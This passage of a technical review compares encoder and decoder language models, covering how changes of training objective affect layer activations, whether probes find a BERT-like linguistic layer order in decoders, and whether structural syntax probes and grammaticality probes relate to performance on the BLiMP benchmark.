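| Model | MNLI, 400M | MNLI, 1B | Retrieval, 400M | Retrieval, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 91.3 | 91.8 | 42.24 | 43.35 |
| Decoder | 88.2 | 89.9 | 39.93 | 41.70 |
| Decoder adapted with masked training | 87.6 | 89.0 | 41.44 | 43.24 |

The 400M encoder beat the adapted 1B decoder by 2.3 points on MNLI. The 1B models were trained on only a third as much data, so the comparison at 400M is fairer, and there the encoder led by 3.7 points. Masked training did not help the decoders on MNLI at either size, but it closed most of the gap in retrieval. The decoder did better on generative tasks, where the 1B decoder averaged 59.0 and an encoder retrained on next-token prediction averaged 52.2.

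Unlike BERT, the adapted decoders predicted each masked token from the activation at the position before it, which kept the one-step shift of next-token prediction. Their objective therefore did not directly train the top layers to rebuild the current token, whereas BERT's does.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text. Masked training generally gave better results on sentence classification and question answering. On labelling individual tokens, such as the words in a person's name, next-token models did as well or better. Voita and colleagues had suggested that next-token training is worse for pretraining partly because it discards information about the current token. That loss should hurt token labelling most, so the result is some evidence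 against their hypothesis. But all 38 models received two-way attention and new training for each task, which may have restored the information.

The two studies disagree about switching objectives. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a next-token model given 22,000 further steps of masked training matched or beat a model trained with masking throughout. Those steps covered about 52 billion tokens, close to the 50 billion that Weller and colleagues gave most of their decoders. But the earlier next-token training covered only 100 billion tokens in the first study, compared with about 2 trillion in the second, and a decoder may be harder to convert after longer training. Another explanation, from Weller and colleagues, is that models learn faster from limited data with next-token training because every token counts towards the loss, and that this advantage shrinks as data grows.

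Both studies measured task performance and did not examine activations. They show that the choice of objective affects what a model can do after fine-tuning, but not which layers account for the difference.

### Activations after a change of objective

Other researchers examined a model's internals after changing its objective. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, trained a French encoder on medical text with next-token prediction and a causal mask, then returned it to masked training. A control model had masked training throughout, on the same data. To compare the two at each layer, they averaged the activations over each text and computed a similarity score called CKA:

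$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' vectors for the same texts, with each column centred on zero. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ record which texts each model places close together. A score of 1 means these patterns match.

The average difference, 1 minus CKA, was 56.5%, not much more than the 49.7% between two masked models that differed only in their random seed. The excess was concentrated in the lowest eight of 22 layers, where the detour changed activations 5 to 44 times as much as a new seed did. Higher layers changed about equally in both comparisons. The difference persisted even when the masked phase was about as long as the detour.

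The changes in the low layers also mattered for performance. The detour raised the average score on eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. With the low layers frozen during the detour, the score was only 59.3, but with the seven layers above them frozen instead, it was 61.2. In a separate test, a linear probe on the frozen CLS vector detected whether a document contained an inserted medical fact with 62.2% accuracy after the detour and 51.6% without it. Both models ended with masked training and two-way attention, so what a probe can find can depend on earlier objectives as well as the current one.

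Temporarily changing the training objective may leave weaker traces in decoders than in encoders. Touchent and de la Clergerie gave Gemma 3 270M a phase of masked training and then returned it to next-token prediction. The resulting difference was 26.3%, compared with 67.2% for a 350M encoder that was switched to next-token prediction and then back to masked training. Next-token training gets an error signal from every token and masked training from only 15%, so next-token training may overwrite earlier changes faster. But the models also differed in family and language, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

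Skean and colleagues measured entropy in versions of Llama 3 8B converted to two-way attention with LLM2Vec. Entropy rose in the version trained without labelled data, as the contrast between BERT and Pythia suggests, but fell below the original model's level in a version that also had supervised training. Two-way attention and masked training therefore do not guarantee high entropy.

Kong and colleagues studied a more drastic switch, to masked diffusion, in which a model with two-way attention generates text by filling in masked positions over several steps. They compared Qwen 2.5 7B with Dream, and Llama 2 7B with DiffuLLaMA. Developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first to do masked diffusion. For each task, Kong and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the right answer, kept the top 1,000, and calculated their average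 layer, weighted by contribution.

| Task | Qwen 2.5 → Dream | Llama 2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a short story | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Completing a year later than a given one | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap between two passages | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The computation moved furthest towards the input in arithmetic and gap-filling, where the answer has to fit constraints across the whole sequence. In the name task, where the preceding text is enough to find the answer, it moved slightly towards the output, and some of the old connections remained important. Removing the connections that Qwen and Dream shared cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%. The year task doesn't fit this pattern as well, because the computation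 moved several layers towards the input even though the preceding text is enough.

These results cover only prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly, and the switch changed the training data and generation procedure as well as the objective and mask. Within those limits, applying the logit lens to one component at a time also revealed less about the answer after the switch. In the original decoders, a few components aligned strongly with particular names or digits. After diffusion training, the alignment was generally weaker and spread over more components.

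## Whether linguistic information appears in the same order of layers

In 2019, Tenney and colleagues reported that BERT's layers follow much the same sequence as older language-processing pipelines. Those pipelines labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and later found names, worked out who did what to whom, and linked pronouns to the things they referred to. If chat models followed this sequence too, a researcher would know roughly where in the network to look for a given property. One reason to doubt that they do is that their training objective differs from BERT's.

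### How the order was measured in BERT

Tenney and colleagues used one kind of probe for eight tasks. The probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For entity labeling, the stretch might be "Toronto" and the label "place". For coreference, the probe receives two stretches, such as "the goalkeeper" and "she", and predicts whether they refer to the same person.

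The probe reads a weighted mix of layers. In the notation of *Derivational Probing* (2025), which restates the method, the mixed vector for token $i$ up to layer $\ell$ is

$$m_i^\ell = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} w_k\, h_i^k$$

where $h_i^0$ is the input vector, before any attention. The weights $w_k$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ scales the result. Training sets the weights and $\gamma$ along with the rest of the probe.

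This mix allows two summaries of where a task's information lies. The centre of gravity comes from a single probe that can use all $L$ layers. It is the average layer number, weighted by how much the probe draws on each layer:

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, w_\ell$$

The expected layer comes from a series of probes. The first can use only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. If $S(\ell)$ is the score of the probe that can use layers 0 to $\ell$, then

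$$E[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\bigl(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\bigr)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bigl(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\bigr)}$$

The expected layer is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer improves the score. Suppose a small model has three layers above its input vectors, and the four part-of-speech probes score 70%, 85%, 90% and 95%. The improvements are 15, 5 and 5 points, so the expected layer is (15 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 3) / 25 = 1.6. If the four coreference scores are 60%, 62%, 68% and 80%, the improvements are 2, 6 and 12 points, and the expected layer is 50 / 20 = 2.5. By this measure, the model resolves parts of speech before coreference.

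In BERT, part of speech came first, followed by parsing, entity types, semantic roles and coreference. Individual sentences did not always follow this order. Tenney and colleagues traced the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits" through the network. Between layers 3 and 7, the predicted type of "toronto" changed from a place to an organisation (a sports team). They concluded that BERT can revise a low-level decision using higher-level information.

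A decoder could not make that revision at "toronto", because "playoffs" and "hits" come later in the sentence. It may therefore do over several tokens what BERT does over several layers at one token, in which case a layer-by-layer probe at the word itself would miss part of the process. The causal mask matters less for coreference, because a pronoun usually follows the noun it refers to.

### Why an average layer does not establish separate stages

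An expected layer is an average, and different profiles can have the same average. If a task's scores at layers 0 to 3 are 70%, 70%, 90% and 90%, all the improvement comes at layer 2. If they are 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%, half the improvement comes at layer 1 and half at layer 3. The expected layer is 2 in both cases. A list of tasks sorted by expected layer therefore looks like a sequence of steps even if every task improves gradually through most of the network.

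The measure also excludes information already present in the input vectors. A probe on layer 0 correctly labels words with only one usual part of speech, so they contribute nothing to later improvements. The expected layer for part of speech therefore mostly describes words whose label depends on context. The result could change with the share of such words in the test sentences, even if the model stays the same.

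Each probe in the series can use all the lower layers, so the expected layer indicates where information first becomes available, but not whether it later fades. Probes trained on one layer at a time can detect this fading, so the two methods can put the same property at different depths without contradicting each other.

Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and concluded that the separation of BERT's layers into pipeline-like stages lacks conclusive support. They do not deny that BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but they argue that depth alone cannot fully explain the pattern.

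*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) had already found signs of gradual change in two other BERT models, the Dutch BERTje and the multilingual mBERT. Its probes had no information about which layers were next to each other, yet their learned mixing weights mostly formed smooth curves when arranged in layer order. The paper takes this to mean that the models add and remove useful information gradually. It also warns that the weights are learned only from the training data, so they do not indicate how important a layer is for new text. That warning applies to the centre of gravity, which depends entirely on such weights, but not to an expected layer computed from scores on held-out sentences.

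### Two word-level properties in 25 models

Few early studies could have tested whether the order extends beyond BERT. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 274 probing studies published up to August 2023. Researchers had run 72% of the probing tasks on BERT but had almost never tested recent decoders such as Pythia and Llama 2.

Li and Subramani have since released two versions of a broader study. The October 2025 preprint, *Echoes of BERT*, covers eight tasks and reports that the hierarchy persists in modern models. *Model Internal Sleuthing*, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, covers only two properties, both of single words, so only the preprint is relevant to whether parsing comes before semantic roles and whether coreference comes last.

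*Model Internal Sleuthing* probes for a word's lemma, or dictionary form, and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. "Walk" and "walked" share a lemma, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. Li and Subramani took sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts. They used 70% of the sentences to train the probes, 10% to choose settings and 20% for testing. When a tokeniser split a word into pieces, they read the activation at the last piece, which in a decoder is the first position that can reflect the whole word.

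They trained a linear probe and an MLP probe with 64 hidden units at each layer. For inflection, they also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees. Random forests needed too much computation for the lemma task because there were thousands of different lemmas.

Linear probes for inflection generally scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer, in both encoders and decoders, and MLP probes did no better. Scores were somewhat lower for Turkish, which builds words from long chains of suffixes, at 0.85 to 0.92. For lemmas, linear accuracy began at 0.8 to 1.0 and declined with depth, from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-large but much less in Pythia 6.9B. The MLP probes lost less accuracy, so part of the decline comes from a change in how the activations encode the lemma, not from its disappearance.

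The decline in lemma information in later layers fits the earlier finding that next-token models lose information about the current token. But the steepest drop was in DeBERTa-v3, an encoder, so next-token prediction cannot be the whole explanation. DeBERTa-v3 may be a special case, because its developers trained it to detect replaced tokens, which does not require its top layers to restore the original word.

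The two properties differ even more in selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task), which was about 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lemmas. Each word has an almost fixed lemma, so both tasks require the probe to recognise the word, and its accuracy is similar on both. The low selectivity therefore does not show that the models fail to represent lemmas.

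The higher selectivity for inflection rules out simple memorisation of individual words, but does not show that the probe detects grammar. A probe that recognised the ending "-ed" could label many past-tense verbs correctly and would still fail on arbitrary labels. Words with the same spelling but different grammatical functions, such as "walk" in "to walk" and "they walk", would be a harder test. Li and Subramani did not analyse such cases separately.

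The causal mask may also affect inflection less than it affects most properties. Much of a word's inflection is visible in the word itself, and the mask hides only the context that follows the word from a decoder. Li and Subramani cite earlier work on multilingual encoders, in which Judit Acs and colleagues found that the preceding context helps predict inflection more than the following context does.

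In these results, information about lemmas is clearest in the first few layers, while information about inflection is not concentrated in any particular layers. This supports a difference between the two properties more than a sequence of stages.

Li and Subramani mention two other studies of decoders that complicate this order. Linyang He and colleagues (2024) used pairs of sentences differing in one grammatical detail and found that GPT-2 captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers, and that word-form features are harder to decode than pure syntax. Emily Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models such as Llama and OLMo move from surface features to abstract ones in their early-to-middle layers, which suggests an earlier transition than in older architectures. The general progression from surface to abstract features may therefore hold in decoders, though possibly at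 different layers.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions

*Model Internal Sleuthing* found the same two patterns in the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 (two sizes) and Llama 3.1 families. Li and Subramani also analysed pretraining checkpoints and found that the structure of inflection stabilises early in pretraining, long before post-training begins, although lexical identity continues to change. This plausibly explains why the inflection pattern persists after instruction tuning. The inputs were ordinary annotated sentences, so the comparison does not show whether the patterns also hold for tokens inside a conversation, which is a chat model's usual input.

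*Holmes* is an older and broader comparison of 59 models on 208 English datasets covering morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer only, so their results can't show the order in which linguistic information appears across layers. They ranked models by mean winning rate, the average share of comparisons in which a model beats the others.

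Among models with up to 220 million parameters, five encoders had a winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for six decoders. The gap was clearest for morphology and syntax. Waldis and colleagues also looked at part-of-speech accuracy on the 20 most common tokens, such as "the". Larger decoders did better than small ones, but even Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did not match encoders with 110 million. The researchers suggest that one-way attention is the cause.

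The choice of layer may also have contributed, since a decoder's last layer is often not its most informative. The 52% and 21% come from linear probes on the last layer, and may not be the best results obtainable from each model's activations.

Instruction tuning had mixed effects in *Holmes*. The table shows how the winning rate changed between base Llama 2 and its chat version, along with the average over all the instruction-tuned models tested:

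| Model | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics | Reasoning | Discourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | −8% | +5% | −6% | −8% | −2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | +9% | +6% | 0% | +7% | +1% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | +24% | +13% | +3% | +3% | +13% |
| Average over all models | +10% | +5% | −3% | +4% | −1% |

Waldis and colleagues interpret the averages as a sign that instruction tuning improves models' ability to mimic language more than their ability to understand it. The evidence for this is thin. The largest gain, 41% for morphology, came from FLAN-UL2, an encoder-decoder model, whereas today's chat models are decoders. The effect also varied with the tuning data. Among models based on Llama 2 13B, Vicuna gained 26% on morphology, while Orca 2's score did not change.

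A winning rate can also exaggerate small differences. If ten models score within one point of each other, a one-point improvement can move a model from last place to first. Instruction tuning could therefore shift the *Holmes* rankings noticeably while leaving the accuracy curves of Li and Subramani almost unchanged.

### How far a layer ranking depends on the method

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested the order in which information appears across layers with a wider range of word properties. They used 58 features based mostly on human ratings and behaviour, including how concrete a word is, how pleasant it seems and how early people learn it. The models were five encoders, including BERT large, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B.

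The researchers obtained each word's vector in three ways: by giving the model the word alone, by putting it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging its vectors over 50 sentences from the web. They then trained a linear probe at each layer and measured its selectivity against shuffled ratings. To locate a feature, they averaged the layers' relative depths, weighting each layer by how far its selectivity exceeded that of the least selective layer.

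In both encoders and decoders, properties such as word frequency tended to appear in earlier layers, and emotional, sensory and social properties in later ones. With vectors averaged over sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' feature positions was above 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Models of the same kind had more similar orders than models of different kinds, and some correlations within each kind exceeded 0.70. Encoders and decoders therefore share a coarse order, but the detailed order in an encoder only weakly predicts the order in a decoder.

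Changing how the vectors were obtained shifted the layer profiles about as much as changing the model. Selectivity peaked in later layers for words without context. For words in context, the profiles were flatter, with selectivity at 80–90% of its maximum through much of the network. A feature's average position can hide this flatness because the calculation first subtracts the worst layer's selectivity, so a feature may count as "early" even though a probe can decode it almost as well from much later layers.

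In encoders, the result also depended on the choice of score. About 30% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network when ranked by raw accuracy, but only 7% were when ranked by selectivity. In decoders, the figure was below 1% with either score.

Even rescaling the activations can change how the layers rank. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Guus Bouwens (2026) trained 128 linear probes on four instruction-tuned models, using 215 prompts from 16 task categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning. The default method used z-scores, which normally means shifting and scaling each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The default layer ranking had a correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations, and only 0.101 with the ranking from activations scaled to the same length.

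A linear probe can in principle compensate for a change in a coordinate's scale by changing the corresponding weight, but a penalty on large weights favours coordinates with large values, which need only small weights. The problem is worse when there are far more coordinates than prompts, because many probes then fit the training data equally well and the scaling helps determine which one the training finds. Scaling every activation to the same length also removes any information carried by the length.

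The experiment used only about 13 prompts per category, so a larger dataset might give steadier rankings. Its categories were kinds of task, not grammatical properties. Bouwens estimates that the design could reliably detect correlations between models only if they were about 0.65 or higher, and therefore defends comparing early, middle and late layers but not an exact ranking. At that coarser level, some categories became decodable earlier than others in all four models, although the models differed in their late layers. In Mistral 7B, for example, accuracy dropped towards the end. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) also notes that the usual progression from surface features through syntax to meaning varies with the architecture and the method of analysis.

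In decoders, as in BERT, information about the word itself tends to be clearest in early layers, while more abstract properties tend to peak later. The exact layer numbers do not carry over, and the idea of separate stages was already doubtful for BERT. In decoders, inflection can be read from every layer and many aspects of word meaning stay close to their peak over long stretches of layers, so the layer where a property is clearest does not mark a point where the model finishes one task and begins another.

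## Syntax trees in activations and grammatical behaviour

A probe can look for a word's part of speech in a single activation, but a parse tree consists of relations between words, so a probe for trees has to compare activations. Hewitt and Manning's 2019 structural probe does this and recovered much of the parse tree from BERT. Researchers have since applied it to decoders and tested whether models whose recovered trees are more accurate also make fewer grammatical mistakes.

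### The structural probe

In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to one other word, its head. The root is usually the main verb. In "Mice often eat cheese", the root is "eat", and the other three words attach to it. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Mice" and "often" are adjacent in the sentence but two links apart in the tree.

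Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix $B$ that maps activations into a smaller space where squared distances match tree distances. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, give the training objective as

$$\min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Bigl|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \Bigr|$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, $d_T$ is the tree distance and $h_i$ is the activation for word $w_i$. With BERT base and a space of 64 dimensions, $B$ has 64 × 768 = 49,152 weights.

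Squaring the distances makes an exact match possible. If "eat" is at the origin and each of the other words is one unit along its own axis, then each of those words is at a squared distance of 1 from "eat" and 2 from the others, as in the tree. Ordinary distances cannot match the tree, because two points that are 1 away from "eat" and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another.

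The table gives the true distances for this sentence, with invented predictions from a probe in brackets.

| | Mice | often | eat | cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 0 | 2 (0.8) | 1 (1.2) | 2 (2.3) |
| often | 2 (0.8) | 0 | 1 (0.9) | 2 (2.1) |
| eat | 1 (1.2) | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 1 (1.1) |
| cheese | 2 (2.3) | 2 (2.1) | 1 (1.1) | 0 |

The errors in the 16 cells add up to 4.0, so the sentence adds 4.0 / 16 = 0.25 to the loss. To get a tree from the predictions, the researcher takes the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance. Here the links are Mice–often, often–eat and eat–cheese. Two of the three are correct, so the score is 67%. This score is usually called UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score). It ignores which word is the head and what the relation is.

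### Trees in decoders

Vigneaux and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on five models, using newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text. The best UUAS was 81.5% for BERT base, 78.8% for DeBERTa-v3 and 76.2% for ModernBERT, a recent encoder. The two decoders fell within that range, at 77.6% for GPT-2 and 78.3% for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. BERT base, GPT-2 and GPT-J all peaked in the eighth layer, although GPT-J has 28 layers and the other two have 12.

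The probe can work in decoders, even though the activation for "Mice" cannot reflect a verb that comes later, because it compares two activations and the one for "eat" can encode that "Mice" is its subject. The causal mask does more harm when the relation between two words depends on a later word. "Mary" attaches directly to "know" in "We know Mary well", but in "We know Mary left" it attaches to "left", which puts it two links from "know". A decoder's activations for "know" and "Mary" are identical in the two sentences, so the probe must predict the same distance in both. This may explain part of BERT's lead, but ModernBERT also has two-way attention and scored below both decoders.

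The probe cannot build trees from word identity alone. When RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was trained on sentences with their words in random order, the probe's best UUAS was 9.3%. But this control does not distinguish syntax from word order, because the shuffled model's activations also carried almost no usable information about which words were close together.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a different method on a much larger decoder, DeepSeek-V3, and reports that sentences with the same structure share a common component in its activations. This suggests that DeepSeek-V3 also encodes syntax at least partly linearly.

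### Relation types as directions

A structural probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because both nouns are one link from the verb in both sentences. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduces a Polar Probe, in which the distance between two words still indicates whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other also indicates the type of relation.

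For a pair of linked words, let $s = h_i - h_j$ and let $t(s)$ be the relation type, such as subject or object. The Polar Probe minimises the structural probe's loss plus $\lambda$ times

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(s,s')\in P}\Bigl(\cos(Bs,Bs') - \mathbb{1}[t(s)=t(s')]\Bigr)^2$$

where $P$ is a set of pairs of links and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the types match and 0 otherwise. Training therefore makes links of the same type point the same way and links of different types point at right angles. To label a new link, the probe compares it with the average vector for each type and picks the type with the largest cosine, ignoring the sign. The sign then shows which word is the head, because swapping the two words reverses the vector.

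The researchers measured how often two links of the same type were better aligned than two links of different types. The result was 95% for the Polar Probe, 74% for the structural probe, and 50%, or chance, for a Polar Probe on a model with random weights. Raw activations reached 80% without any probe, probably because, according to the paper, words with the same part of speech cluster together, so the difference between a noun and a verb already points in a fairly consistent direction.

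The share of links with the correct words, direction and label was 70.2% for BERT large, 62.9% for Llama 2 7B and 60.6% for Mistral 7B. BERT's lead is larger than in the UUAS results, even though Llama and Mistral each have about 20 times as many parameters. The causal mask may again explain some of the gap.

### What else the distances reflect

A probe can score well on ordinary text partly by linking words that are close together. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural and polar probes on the same three models, using 80,000 constructed sentences. Putting just three words between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the link between them by about 40 percentage points.

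A noun between the subject and the verb also caused probe errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe often linked "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. The problem was worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and somewhat milder in BERT large. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree, but the distance between the linked words mattered more. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the pair "fox protects" is the deepest, but its words are also the closest together, and probes found such pairs most reliably.

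Word predictability had little effect on the probes' accuracy, so they do not merely detect familiar phrases. They also did far better than a baseline that uses only word distance. Their bias towards neighbouring words could come from their training, because most links in the training text join adjacent words. It could also come from the language model, if it represents distant relations less accurately or in a non-linear form.

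Vigneaux and colleagues scored 42 grammatical relations separately and found that accuracy also depends on the words involved. Probes did well on fixed combinations, such as a passive verb and its auxiliary, and badly on links between clauses, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them". Three properties of a relation explained 74% of the variation in BERT's scores: the average distance between the two words (on a log scale), the spread of those distances and the variety of words that can serve as the head. Other things being equal, relations with twice the average distance scored about 17 points lower.

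To measure the variety of heads, they used an entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often word $x$ is the head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of words $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 1. More varied heads went with lower scores in all five models. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret this as a limit on abstraction, because the choice of words should matter little if models represented a relation such as "subject of" fully abstractly. A single linear map may also fit varied words less well, which would lower the scores.

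The predicted distances can contain information that dependency trees lack. *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (Kennedy, 2025) compared sentences such as "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". Their dependency trees are identical, but generative syntax, a theory with more elaborate trees, assigns "wanted" a larger embedded clause. In BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5, the predicted distances between content words supported this difference, but distances to the word "to" did not fit the theory. The study used only six verbs of each kind, so differences in the verbs' meanings could also have affected the distances.

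### Tree scores and grammatical accuracy in 32 models

If models rely on these trees, one might expect a model with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical errors. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 21 decoders, seven encoders and four encoder-decoder models. The largest had 8 billion parameters, and none was a chat model.

They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 English sentence pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other differs minimally, as in "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. It does not have to answer a question or generate any text.

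Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes on the Penn Treebank: the structural probe, an orthogonal version of it, and a head-word probe. The orthogonal version replaces $B$ with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each coordinate. The head-word probe predicts each word's head, so it captures the direction of each dependency. They subtracted each word's input vector from its activation to reduce the influence of word identity. They then chose a well-performing layer for each model and applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

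A model with generally better activations might do well on both probing and BLiMP even if it did not use syntax trees. The researchers therefore added a control probe that needs no syntax. It predicts the distance between two words' vectors in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one vector regardless of context. The probe compares only words with the same part of speech, so it cannot succeed by detecting grammatical category.

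They then fitted a line through the 32 models for each probe:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score} + \varepsilon$$

The table shows the slope $\beta_1$, with the p-value in brackets. The p-values for single phenomena include a correction for running many tests.

| | Structural | Orthogonal | Head word | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.133 (0.117) | 0.127 (0.157) | 0.000 (0.998) | 0.127 (0.165) |
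| Reflexives ("themselves") | 0.165 (0.019) | 0.173 (0.002) | 0.102 (1.0) | 0.025 (1.0) |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.108 (1.0) | −0.119 (1.0) | −0.205 (1.0) | −0.343 (0.178) |
| Questions with a gap | −0.028 (1.0) | −0.100 (1.0) | −0.125 (1.0) | −0.193 (1.0) |
| Irregular forms | −0.046 (1.0) | −0.093 (1.0) | −0.120 (1.0) | 0.287 (0.009) |

A slope of 0.133 means that a tree score 10 points higher was associated with BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher. The structural probe explained about 5% of the variation between models, and the control probe had almost the same slope. However, the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 32 models. The true slope could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.30 (p = 0.117), so the result does not rule out a modest relationship.

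A syntax probe predicted accuracy for only one phenomenon, reflexives. Agarwal and colleagues advise caution even about this result, because the control probe, which contains no information about sentence structure, predicted accuracy on irregular forms. That correlation disappeared when they trained the control on the layers chosen for the head-word probe. A single significant result among so many tests is therefore weak evidence that a model's trees explain its behaviour.

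They also looked at the one link that seems necessary for each decision. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb must agree with "prints", so the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". They counted a match when the probe found the link and the model passed, or when the probe missed it and the model failed. For most models, only 40–60% of cases matched in three of four difficult test sets.

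The match rate is hard to interpret. If a model passes 90% of pairs and the probe finds the critical link in 50%, the match rate must be between 40% and 60%, and it reaches only 60% even if the model never fails when the link is present. These sentences also have another noun between the subject and the verb, a structure that misled probes in the 2025 study by Diego-Simón and colleagues. The probe may therefore fail to find a link that the model represents correctly.

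Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem with match rates. For each model, they compared tree scores on sentences from pairs the model passed with those from pairs it failed. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 test sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they passed.

### A probe for grammaticality

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, had more success with a probe that predicts whether a whole sentence is grammatical. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the activation at the last token, usually a punctuation mark.

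They tested the probe on six base models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, and compared it with the average log-probability each model assigned to a sentence's tokens. On BLiMP pairs, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right about 84% of the time, and log-probability 78%. On subject–verb agreement, the figures were 94% and 82%. The probe did worse than log-probability on some phenomena, including ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out a repeated phrase (78% against 86%).

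The probe's advantage over log-probability was larger when comparisons were not limited to minimal pairs. When any grammatical BLiMP sentence could be compared with any ungrammatical one, the probe ranked the grammatical one higher 76% of the time, against about 60% for log-probability. Probability is a poor guide here because it also depends on how common the words are and how likely the described event is, so an ungrammatical sentence about everyday things can be more probable than a grammatical one about something unusual.

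The probe did worse than log-probability on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but differ in plausibility, so it does not simply detect odd sentences. A probe trained only on English also outperformed log-probability on most tests in six other languages, though not on Dutch sentence pairs. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because it learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples and log-probability involved no such training.

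### From decoding to behaviour

The results for trees and for grammaticality are compatible because the two probes recover different properties. "Prints" is the subject of the verb in both "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the incorrect version with "aggravates". The tree links the verb to the noun it must agree with, but it has the same links in both sentences, so it cannot be used alone to tell which verb form is correct. The grammaticality probe learns to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which is close to what BLiMP tests.

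Agarwal and colleagues' main analysis compares models, while Wang and colleagues compare sentences within one model. Suppose three models have tree scores of 70%, 75% and 80% and all pass 82% of BLiMP pairs. The slope across models would be zero, but each model might still use its trees in every sentence. The lack of a correlation across models is therefore weak evidence that any one model does not use its trees.

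The grammaticality probe's success also does not establish that it explains behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on the activations judged more BLiMP pairs correctly than the model's own probabilities did, so some of the information in the activations apparently does not affect those probabilities in the way the test requires. Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly, with a few examples in the prompt, whether sentences were grammatical, and the probe was more accurate than the answers for every model and dataset. They excluded instruction-tuned models because post-training changes the next-token probabilities, so the size of these gaps in chat models is unclear.

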